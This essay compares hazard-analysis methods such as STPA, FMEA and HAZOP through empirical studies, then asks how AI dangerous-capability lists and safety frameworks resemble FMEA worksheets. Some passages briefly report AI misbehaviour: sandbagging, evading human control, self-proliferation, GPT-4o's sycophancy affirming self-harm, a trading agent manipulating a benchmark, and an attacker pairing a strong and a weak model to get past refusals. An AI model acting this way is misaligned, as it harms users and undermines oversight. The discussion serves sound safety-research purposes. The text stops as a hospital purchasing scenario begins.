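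The FMEA contained 21 hazards and the STPA 22. In their text, the team reported that 13 hazards were common to both, 9 appeared only in the STPA and 8 only in the FMEA. Their table of matches gives a different result: 11 of the STPA hazards have no match in the FMEA. The other 11 match 13 FMEA rows, because two of them cover two rows each. The 9 probably comes from subtracting 13 from 22. The percentages that the team gave for each type of hazard also fit 11 rather than 9, and they convert to these counts:

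| Type of hazard | Only in STPA (11) | Only in FMEA (8) | In both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component interaction | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because a hazard can belong to several types. Only the STPA found unique hazards from component interaction, as its supporters would predict, but it found just two.

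In three of the hazards found only by STPA, the car brakes automatically when it doesn't need to. The hazards found only by FMEA include failed handovers between automatic and manual braking, a slow operating system, and an attacker impersonating a sensor. For the STPA, Sulaman worked through the signals on a control diagram that showed neither an operating system nor an attacker. Five of the eight hazards found only by FMEA had the highest severity rating, so a manufacturer that replaced this FMEA with this STPA would have missed some serious hazards.

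The counts also depend on what counts as a match. The STPA lists a missing brake signal caused by a fault in the brake controller, and the FMEA lists a brake controller that fails to activate the brakes. The team counted each as unique to its method, although they describe nearly the same event. The team also left wrong input from the radar and camera unmatched, though it appears on both lists. A missing warning is on both lists too, but the team matched it only to a warning that stops too soon. If these three pairs were treated as matches, STPA would have 8 unique hazards and FMEA would have 6.

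Some of the gaps come from the analysts more than from the methods. The team gave false activation of the brakes as an example of a failure mode when explaining FMEA, but Beer's worksheet has no row for it. The STPA missed the accident in which a gentle touch on the brake pedal resets the system, although the method should help to find it. The analysts included an unsafe reset signal in the STPA table but rated it negligible because they assumed the automatic brakes would still prevent a crash, when in fact the brakes would not come on after a reset.

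The analyses differ most clearly in the causes they list. The FMEA gives only "software defect" as the cause of a warning that does not appear. The STPA lists several causes of a missing warning signal, each of which an engineer can check: a poor algorithm for assessing the risk, an incomplete process model, wrong information about the car or the obstacle, a lost or late message, and a broken indicator.

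Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other, since neither found everything. But there were too few analysts to tell how much of the difference was due to the method and how much to the person using it.

### An experiment with students

To separate the two, a trial needs several analysts for each method. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Most were master's students with little experience of safety analysis.

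Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. By the end, one group had applied each method to each system. The students had two hours of training before each task and two hours to complete it. Their job was to list software safety requirements, the conditions that the software must meet to keep the system safe. The averages were:

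| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found STPA significantly more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001), but it also took significantly longer.

They call the first row of the table "recall", which normally means the share of all the requirements that a method finds. Nobody had a complete list of requirements for the three systems, so they divided each method's total by the number of requirements the three methods produced between them. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent. This would happen only if no two groups ever found the same requirement, which is unlikely, or if duplicates counted more than once. The figure therefore mostly measures how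 much each group wrote down, and a group could raise it by splitting one requirement into two. The number of types is harder to inflate this way, and STPA leads FMEA there by only seven percentage points.

STPA's advantage also looks smaller relative to the time spent. The STPA groups reported 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups, but only about 10 per cent more per minute. However, the STPA groups used nearly all of their 120 minutes, so they might have found more in a longer session.

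Although 21 students took part, each average comes from only three group reports. The students were also beginners, and professionals might do better with a method they have used for years. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not tell the students what they expected to find, which reduces one source of bias. However, their research group had some stake in the result, since one of its students was developing software for STPA. The study is still better evidence than results from a single pair of analysts, because each group used every method.

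### Second looks at finished analyses

In many other comparisons, a new team applies STPA to a system that engineers have already analyzed with older methods, and looks for anything extra. Sulaman and colleagues describe two such studies, both co-authored by Leveson. In one, STPA identified all the causes in the fault tree analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and further causes in its software and design. In the other, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and none of them was in either of the two official analyses.

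The best-known comparison of this kind concerns ARP 4761, an aircraft safety assessment standard whose methods include fault trees and FMEA. The standard demonstrates these methods on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson, Wilkinson and colleagues redid this example with STPA in *A Comparison of STPA and the ARP 4761 Safety Assessment Process* (2014). They concluded that STPA identified hazards that the standard's process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. They were not neutral, since they wrote in the abstract of a companion paper, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, that they believed the standard was of limited use for modern, software-intensive aircraft and that a better approach was needed.

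Engineers debated the report on a system safety mailing list. Matthew Squair pointed out that the report had compared STPA with the standard's worked example. An example written to teach a method may well be less thorough than the assessment of a real aircraft. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a normal way to compare methods, but he was wary of generalizing from it. He noted a common retort to such papers, that any PhD student can improve a technique until it works better on a chosen example. He thought people draw the wrong lesson from this, because if many papers show gaps in the traditional methods, those methods very probably have gaps.

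Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, also gave examples from real flights. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth pitched up and down without any command from the pilots, because of a software error that the usual analyses had missed. In 2008, the flight control computers of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, accepted false readings from a faulty unit, and the aircraft pitched in the same way, injuring people. These cases are strong evidence that the older methods miss real dangers, but they do not show that STPA would have caught them.

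Ladkin agreed with Leveson that the industry needs better methods, and he counted STPA among them. But he thought engineers could improve a great deal just by adding a check for completeness to FMEA and fault trees, which have none. He also recalled that in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book with Alloy, a language for modelling and checking software designs, and found problems that the STPA had missed. Jan Sanders, a member of Ladkin's group, then used another method and found some that Jackson seemed to have missed.

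A second analysis will often add something to the first, whatever the methods. In the comparisons for the spacecraft, the ocean procedure and the wheel brakes, STPA was always the second analysis, so some of its extra findings may be due to a fresh look at the system. Researchers could measure this effect by having a second team repeat the original method and seeing how much that team adds.

### A hazard that turned out to be real

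Leveson regards a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) as the most scientific comparison between STPA and HAZOP, in which a team looks for deviations from the intended design. They studied a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had carried out a HAZOP that led to 436 recommended actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The HAZOP had not identified one contributing factor, a missing requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down.

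A separate team then analysed the system with STPA. The team knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It still anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant needed.

The two methods gave similar results for physical problems such as blocked valves. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing or unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, or conflicts between controllers. For example, an automatic shutdown might begin just as an operator commands a valve to open. An automatic shutdown that works in every case except one could also mislead operators.

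This study avoids two common problems, because the STPA team did not know about the accident and the fire showed that at least one of their findings mattered. But the test favoured STPA, because it used a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed the hazard that led to the fire. On that hazard, STPA could not do worse than HAZOP. A fairer sample would also include plants where HAZOP had caught the important flaws, to see how many of them STPA would miss. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also appears to be one of the study's authors.

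Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP and that the published ones have weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses put STPA at a disadvantage. The HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often new to their method and apply it badly.

### Would the same analysts find the same hazards again?

If two people using STPA on the same system get very different lists, or one person gets a different list a month later, a single comparison is weak evidence about the method. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined STPA and two other systems-based methods, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS. It measured how consistently analysts reproduced their own results when they repeated the analysis, and how well the results agreed with an independent standard.

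They scored the results using signal detection theory, which counts wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose the standard is a list of 40 risks, and an analyst names 50, of which 30 are on the list. The analyst has 30 hits, 10 misses and 20 false alarms. An analyst who simply names more risks will probably get more hits, but also more false alarms.

STPA identified the most risks of the three methods, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and Hulme and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the methods. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that judge a method by how many hazards it produces. It does not show that the older methods are more consistent, because the study did not test FMEA, fault trees or HAZOP.

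The study measured whether analysts agree with themselves, not whether they agree with each other, which is usually harder to achieve because they bring different knowledge to the task. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using Net-HARMS performed poorly, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. If the same is true of STPA, several analysts working separately and combining their lists would find more than one analyst could, though teams using FMEA might gain just as much.

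Dallat and Salmon also asked experts to review the false alarms, and the experts judged that some could be credible risks. An analyst may therefore score lower for finding a danger that the standard omits. This problem affects every comparison that uses an expert's list as the correct answer.

### From hazards to accidents

Without a complete list of hazards, researchers can only estimate how many both methods missed. One way is to do what biologists do to count the fish in a lake, which is to mark and release some, then see what fraction of a second catch is marked. For the car, the FMEA matched 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is about 42, twice its 21 rows, but the two analyses together found only 30. If the three similar pairs count as matches, the estimate falls to 33 and the number found to 28.

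Both estimates are rough because they assume that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two analysts worked independently. Both analysts are likely to notice the obvious hazards, which makes the estimates too low. Neither analysis included the accident with the gentle touch on the brake pedal.

A longer list of hazards is also useful only if engineers act on it to prevent accidents. Google has used STPA to prevent a different kind of loss, outages in its online services. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that STPA revealed previously unknown problems, which engineers fixed before they could cause outages. The company began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40 and later expanded the programme.

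This is useful evidence that engineers can apply STPA to large software systems and act on the results. It is weaker evidence that STPA reduces outages, because nobody can observe whether a corrected problem would have caused one. Google's overall record would not show this either. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that failures had become rarer over 25 years even as the services grew, and they credit the company's earlier reliability methods. To isolate STPA's effect, Google would have to compare similar services analysed with different methods.

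The trials give engineers good reason to use STPA in addition to an older method for systems that depend heavily on software. STPA often reveals hazards that the older method missed, and it tends to give more specific causes, especially where feedback is missing or controllers interact. The evidence does not justify dropping FMEA or HAZOP, since in the car trial FMEA found serious hazards that STPA did not.

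None of these trials measured whether organizations that use STPA have fewer accidents. Severe accidents are rare, so a direct test would need many organizations and many years. A more practical test would use older systems whose accidents and near misses are already on record, chosen without regard to which method had failed on them. Several experienced teams would apply each method to each system, with equal time and no knowledge of what later went wrong. The researchers would then count how many of the recorded events each team had predicted.

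## Are lists of dangerous capabilities a kind of component failure analysis?

The teams in these trials searched a car, a train door or a chemical plant for ways it could cause harm. AI developers search mainly for abilities, which they choose in advance. Their lists have nearly the same columns as an FMEA worksheet, but an entry usually describes something the model does well.

### Where the lists came from

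Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published an early list of dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The group included staff of three leading AI developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test models for abilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

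"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and self-proliferation includes its ability to escape its computing environment and earn money to rent servers.

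Shevlane and colleagues did not claim the list was complete. They left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although these could also contribute to a disaster. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous abilities, and pointed out that people or other AI systems could supply an ability the model lacked. They also set aside structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, because tests of a model reveal less about them.

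In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. This policy is a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks a developer tracks and what the developer does when a model reaches a threshold. These frameworks have since become a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document to show how its practices meet the Californian and EU requirements.

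### What the current lists contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates Tracked Categories from Research Categories, which cover capabilities the company is still studying. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, so the categories may change.

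The table's entry for Google DeepMind follows *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has its own list, and developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Named risks | Provision for other risks |
|---|---|---|
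| Anthropic | Making known types of chemical or biological weapon; developing new ones; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Must publish its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess |
| OpenAI | Tracked: biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, among others | Research Categories for emerging capabilities |
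| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; instrumental reasoning | No explicit process |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights |

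A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and instrumental reasoning here means planning that could help a model get around human control.

The lists overlap, but a developer's choice of list still matters. A model exceptionally good at manipulating people would be a concern under Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code, but manipulation is neither a tracked category at OpenAI nor one of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

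Of the four, only the EU code explicitly requires a search for risks that are not on the list. Anthropic has to explain its choice of risks, which is useful to critics, but it could do so without looking for new ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents Research Categories as a way to keep up with emerging capabilities, but these are still categories that someone at OpenAI has already thought of.

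OpenAI also filters which capabilities it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A severe danger that nobody knows how to measure would therefore not qualify, though OpenAI could still study it.

### From scenario to safeguard

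Each entry on a list begins with a threat scenario, which describes how somebody could use a model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it without being asked. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a person with only an undergraduate science degree makes a chemical or biological weapon with a model's help.

The developer then tests whether a model has the necessary ability, using practical tasks, questions and expert judgement. It compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. For the weapon scenario, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background. Anthropic's safeguards include programs called classifiers, which detect and block dangerous exchanges, and measures against theft of the model.

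OpenAI's model Astra went through these stages in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage.

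According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made Astra less likely to comply with harmful cyber requests, and planned to monitor its activity and release it first to a limited group. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

A threshold can exist for some time without a safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current framework, criticised OpenAI for not yet specifying how it would respond to Critical capabilities. It also pointed out that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model's protection against misalignment could therefore depend on whether it crossed the cyber threshold.

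### The list as a worksheet

OpenAI does not publish an FMEA of Astra, but its announcements contain enough to reconstruct a row. The worksheet's columns run down the left side:

| FMEA worksheet | Capability list | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Model | Astra |
| Function | Tasks that people use the model for | Coding and legitimate security work |
| Failure mode | Dangerous capability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance |
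| Cause | Source of the ability, and of its harmful use | Progress in coding and cybersecurity; an attacker, or misalignment |
| Effect | Harm in the threat scenario | Break-ins at many well-protected systems |
| Severity | Level of capability | Critical |
| Occurrence | No published rating | None |
| Detectability | Reliability of the tests | Uncertain on 7 August, settled by 1 September |
| Remedy | Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, limited release |

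Several of these matches are loose. An engineer can write down what a brake controller is for, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never listed. The severity column is also misleading, since OpenAI's "Critical" label describes how capable the model is. OpenAI considers the severity of the harm earlier, when it decides whether to track a capability.

The occurrence column is empty because, as Stelling and colleagues found, none of the twelve companies publishes probability scores for its scenarios. Omitting them may be wise, since the probability that the FMEA of the car gave for an attacker impersonating a sensor had little basis. But without any estimate, a reader cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

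Detectability is a serious problem in both methods. A test can miss an ability if the testers do not draw it out. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

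### The model as a component

In an FMEA, the unit of analysis is a part. In a capability test, it is usually a model, which is only one part of the products and organisations that use it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, consider this a basic mistake when people treat the results as evidence of safety. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases.)

In systems-theoretic analysis, safety emerges from interactions among software, people and organisations. Scores for alignment, fairness or resistance to manipulated inputs describe only the model, because testers can measure them without the rest of the system. On this view, good scores are necessary for a safe system but cannot establish that it is safe. Kroll and colleagues likewise object to companies that add filters or a second model to check the first, and then rely on these additions for safety.

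One of their examples is a US healthcare model that helped select high-risk patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still misdirected the care.

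Another example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that one of its subsystems had already worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version had important differences, so success in the tanker was poor evidence about how the subsystem would work in the MAX. Nobody told pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

A defender of capability tests could reply that a general model used everywhere does much more than a component such as a valve, which has one job. The model may plan a task, write the code, operate the tools and check the result, so some of the interactions that a systems analyst would look for between parts now happen inside it. Many products may also depend on the same model, which would make a dangerous ability available in all of them at once. Testing the model therefore reveals far more about the world's exposure to harm than testing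 a valve does.

Kroll and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that treating a large model as one component may seem to reduce the interactions, but they argue that it only groups a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions together, so the interactions remain but the analyst no longer sees them.

Their argument is much stronger against a reassuring test result than against an alarming one. If Astra can break into well-protected systems, that matters even though the test covered only the model. If a model fails to break in during a test, it might still succeed with better tools, more time or a person's help. OpenAI's description of the Critical threshold includes "the right tools and access", which depend on the system around the model.

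Kroll and colleagues would probably not welcome using their argument to improve capability lists, because they reject the question of risk from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from harms in real systems. One can accept their point about components without rejecting the question, since engineers also analyse aircraft that nobody has built yet.

### One entry at a time

Developers mostly assess listed capabilities separately, as engineers do with the rows of an FMEA. A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers who try it have a 50 per cent chance of completing the first, then 10 per cent for the second and 40 per cent for the third. Their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. Suppose also that a developer decides its model must not raise this above 5 per cent.

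If the model's skill at persuasion raises the chance of completing the first step to 80 per cent, the attackers' overall chance becomes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 3.2 per cent. If its skill at coding instead raises the chance of completing the second step to 20 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4 per cent. Assessors who considered each skill alone would clear both, but a model with both skills raises the overall chance to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, which is above the limit.

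The nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named form only 36 pairs and 84 triples, so the number of combinations is not the main obstacle, though it was for component failures. Assessors could examine the most worrying combinations, and Shevlane and colleagues recommended judging a model by its whole profile of capabilities. Combinations that include ordinary abilities missing from the list are much harder to examine.

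Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk as well as each threat. Assessors can consider combinations there, though the policy does not specify how.

### Where the list ends

An FMEA or a capability list contains only the hazards that its writers thought of. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit SaferAI, looked at what companies promise to do about hazards missing from their lists. They scored each company's framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means the framework does not mention a practice, and 10 per cent means it gives the practice only a bare acknowledgement.

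Scores for risk identification ranged from 7 to 32 per cent, with a median of 16, and OpenAI scored highest. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on processes for finding previously unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, but none of the twelve companies described a process intended to find them.

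The companies also gave little justification for the risks they left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying exclusions. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not explain which criteria the excluded risks failed to meet. Cohere, a smaller developer, said it excluded nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered the research on them immature. Immature research is a weak reason for ignoring a risk, since it only leaves us unsure about it.

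These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less to find new risks than it has promised. The benchmark was also deliberately demanding. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 47 per cent for risk identification. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force. The newer policy requires Anthropic to publish selection criteria, which should make exclusions easier to challenge.

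A capability list is harder to check for completeness than an FMEA. Engineers can compare an FMEA worksheet with the drawings to confirm that every part has a row, but nobody has a comparable list of a general model's abilities.

### When success is the danger

The comparison breaks down most clearly in the failure mode column. A brake that does not activate has failed to do its job, but when Astra finds an unknown flaw in a company's software, it does what a security engineer would want. The same act is dangerous if the person asking is a thief, or if the model has gone beyond its instructions.

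This makes a dangerous capability more like an unsafe control action than a component failure, because the context makes it unsafe. The usual remedy for a failure mode is to make the part more reliable, but making Astra more reliable would make it better at break-ins. OpenAI's safeguards instead restrict who can use the ability and for what, and according to Business Standard, the company expects them to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

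### Lists that start from feared outcomes

Engineers fill in an FMEA from the parts upwards, but capability lists often start from a harm and work back to the capabilities that could cause it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company first decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable, then trace the pathways to that harm and work out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The paper advises companies to use the calculation only as a guide, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

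Meta's framework has some of this structure. It begins with an outcome, such as the fully automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network, then describes a scenario and the abilities that would enable it. This is closer to a fault tree than to an FMEA and, like a fault tree, it covers only the outcomes someone has chosen to start from and the pathways they think of.

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds depend on conditions outside the model. The one for misaligned systems applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and to use subterfuge. An unchanged model could meet it after a change in its permissions. The threshold for automated research can be met if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause, which nobody could find by testing a model in isolation.

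Anthropic also has to defend the coverage of its scenarios. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight claims in the argument about misaligned systems. An FMEA worksheet has no place for such a claim. Writing the claim down lets reviewers challenge it, though it may still be false.

### Rules for the organisation

Safety frameworks also contain measures that have no counterpart in an FMEA because they control the developer. Anthropic must have a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions about training and releasing models. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures.

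In STAMP, all of these would belong in the control structure. The officer is a controller, and staff reports are feedback that could correct the officer's picture of what is happening. A capability list inside such a framework has more support than a worksheet that engineers file away, if the people who receive the feedback act on it.

Other companies have much less of this. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median governance score was 20 per cent, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic had the highest governance score, 49 per cent, but like every other company it scored no more than 10 per cent on finding unknown risks.

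## What does general capability add to the problem of incomplete lists?

Gaps in a list of dangers are easier to find when the system has only one job. A generally capable system has no fixed job, so some argue that capability lists are bound to be incomplete, however carefully developers write them.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from three premises:

1. Whether an ability causes harm depends on the context as well as the ability.
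2. A generally capable system has an open-ended set of tasks and contexts.
3. A capability list is finite, and people write it in advance.

The conclusion is that some routes to severe harm will be missing from the list.

The premise about context is well supported. A model that misreads an instruction in a chat produces a wrong sentence, but if it can also operate software, the same mistake may change records or permissions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, therefore treat safety as a property of the whole set-up in which a model works. Their article offers a framework but no new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on how and where people deploy AI systems and how others respond.

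The premise about open-ended tasks is close to the definition of general capability. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, adds that people often discover a system's unexpected abilities only after it is in use. The premise about lists is true of any list, although developers can revise theirs.

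Even so, the conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because a finite list can cover an unlimited number of cases if its entries are general enough. A smoke alarm covers every fire that makes smoke, including fires with causes that nobody has thought of. The argument also depends on the assumption that the routes to severe harm are too varied for any short list of abilities to cover, and most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

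*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two sets to describe the problem. K_relevant contains every behaviour and capability that matters in the contexts under assessment, and K_assessed contains those that tests have adequately characterised. The gap is everything in the first set but not the second. An ability can be in the gap because nobody listed it, or because it was listed but tested poorly. Bengio and colleagues consider current tests insufficient to rule out any given harmful capability. But the 2026 paper cautions that a gap only creates uncertainty and does not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. Likewise, the argument from generality could show that unlisted routes exist without showing that any of them is likely.

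### Where unlisted routes come from

Some routes to harm go unlisted because people use general models for so many things. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to Bengio and colleagues, it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. They also cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where users' discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. These harms were far smaller than the mass deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, but they arose when people used a model for personal companionship, which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

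Other routes combine abilities that assessors would tolerate separately. The calculation about a three-step attack showed how this can happen within one model, but the abilities can also belong to different models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. The paper also describes an experiment in which an attacker combined a strong model with a weak one. Each may seem safe separately, because the strong model refuses harmful requests and the weak one lacks the skill to fulfil them. The attacker got a script from the strong model and used the weak one to complete a hacking task.

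General capability might first appear in a group of AI agents, before any single agent has it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that one agent coordinates while others search for news, extract figures from company filings and run the analysis. The group can produce the report although no member could do so alone. If such groups came to handle most of the tasks that people can do, tests of the individual agents would not reveal it. This is a hypothesis. Hammond and colleagues also call their discussion of emergent group abilities speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk.

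Unlike a valve, a planning system also searches for routes to its goal, and it may find some that the people who wrote the list did not consider. Hammond and colleagues report that a trading program trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled others about the state of the market. This searching makes gaps in a list more dangerous than random omissions would be, because if safeguards block the listed routes, the system continues to search among the unlisted ones.

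An incomplete list may still help, because the routes it leaves out may be less effective for the AI system. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of spoofing, the practice of placing orders intending to cancel them. The researchers adapted spoofing to evade successively better detectors, but it became less effective.

### The missing operating envelope

Hazard analysis normally presupposes an operating envelope, which is the range of conditions for which engineers design a system. Analysts cannot identify the worst-case conditions around a system unless they know where it will operate. For example, the analysts of the automatic brakes could decide whether to include wet roads and worn tyres because they knew the car would be on a road.

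In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects that most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without asking where people will use it. She argues that the lack of an envelope for general models has made evaluating their risk "intractable", because they have too many possible applications. Her examples included GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which could do far less than current agents, so the problem has probably grown. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also lists general-purpose capabilities among the challenges to conventional bounded analysis.

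Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, instead of trying to assess a general model for every conceivable task. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular design of aircraft against specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for use anywhere. Her proposal is based on the operational design domain, an idea from automated driving. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its developers specify the conditions in which it should work. For an AI system, the description would cover the application, the people involved and their roles, the data and interfaces, the groups that could suffer discrimination, and the assets that need protection. Khlaaf also criticises attempts to catalogue every possible harm from AI, because they do not help an analyst identify which harms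 apply to a particular system.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to military agents. Testers could require a bounded description of the mission and permitted behaviour for each agent that goes into service, then choose test scenarios within those bounds. The underlying model would still be general, but testers would know what they had to cover.

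This is a good answer for organisations that are willing and able to keep a system within its bounds. It does not help against misuse, since a person who wants to make a weapon will not keep to the declared purpose. An agent that can write code and use the internet may also be able to leave its envelope unless something outside the agent prevents it. Even if every agent stays within its envelope, assessing one deployment at a time can miss how thousands of deployments affect one another.

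### The hospital purchasing case

Imagine 3,000 hospitals that each use 100 doses of a medicine a week and keep only a few days' supply. Wholesalers hold another 600,000 doses, enough for two weeks. The hospitals all buy through AI purchasing assistants that run on the same model, which has passed every dangerous-capability test.

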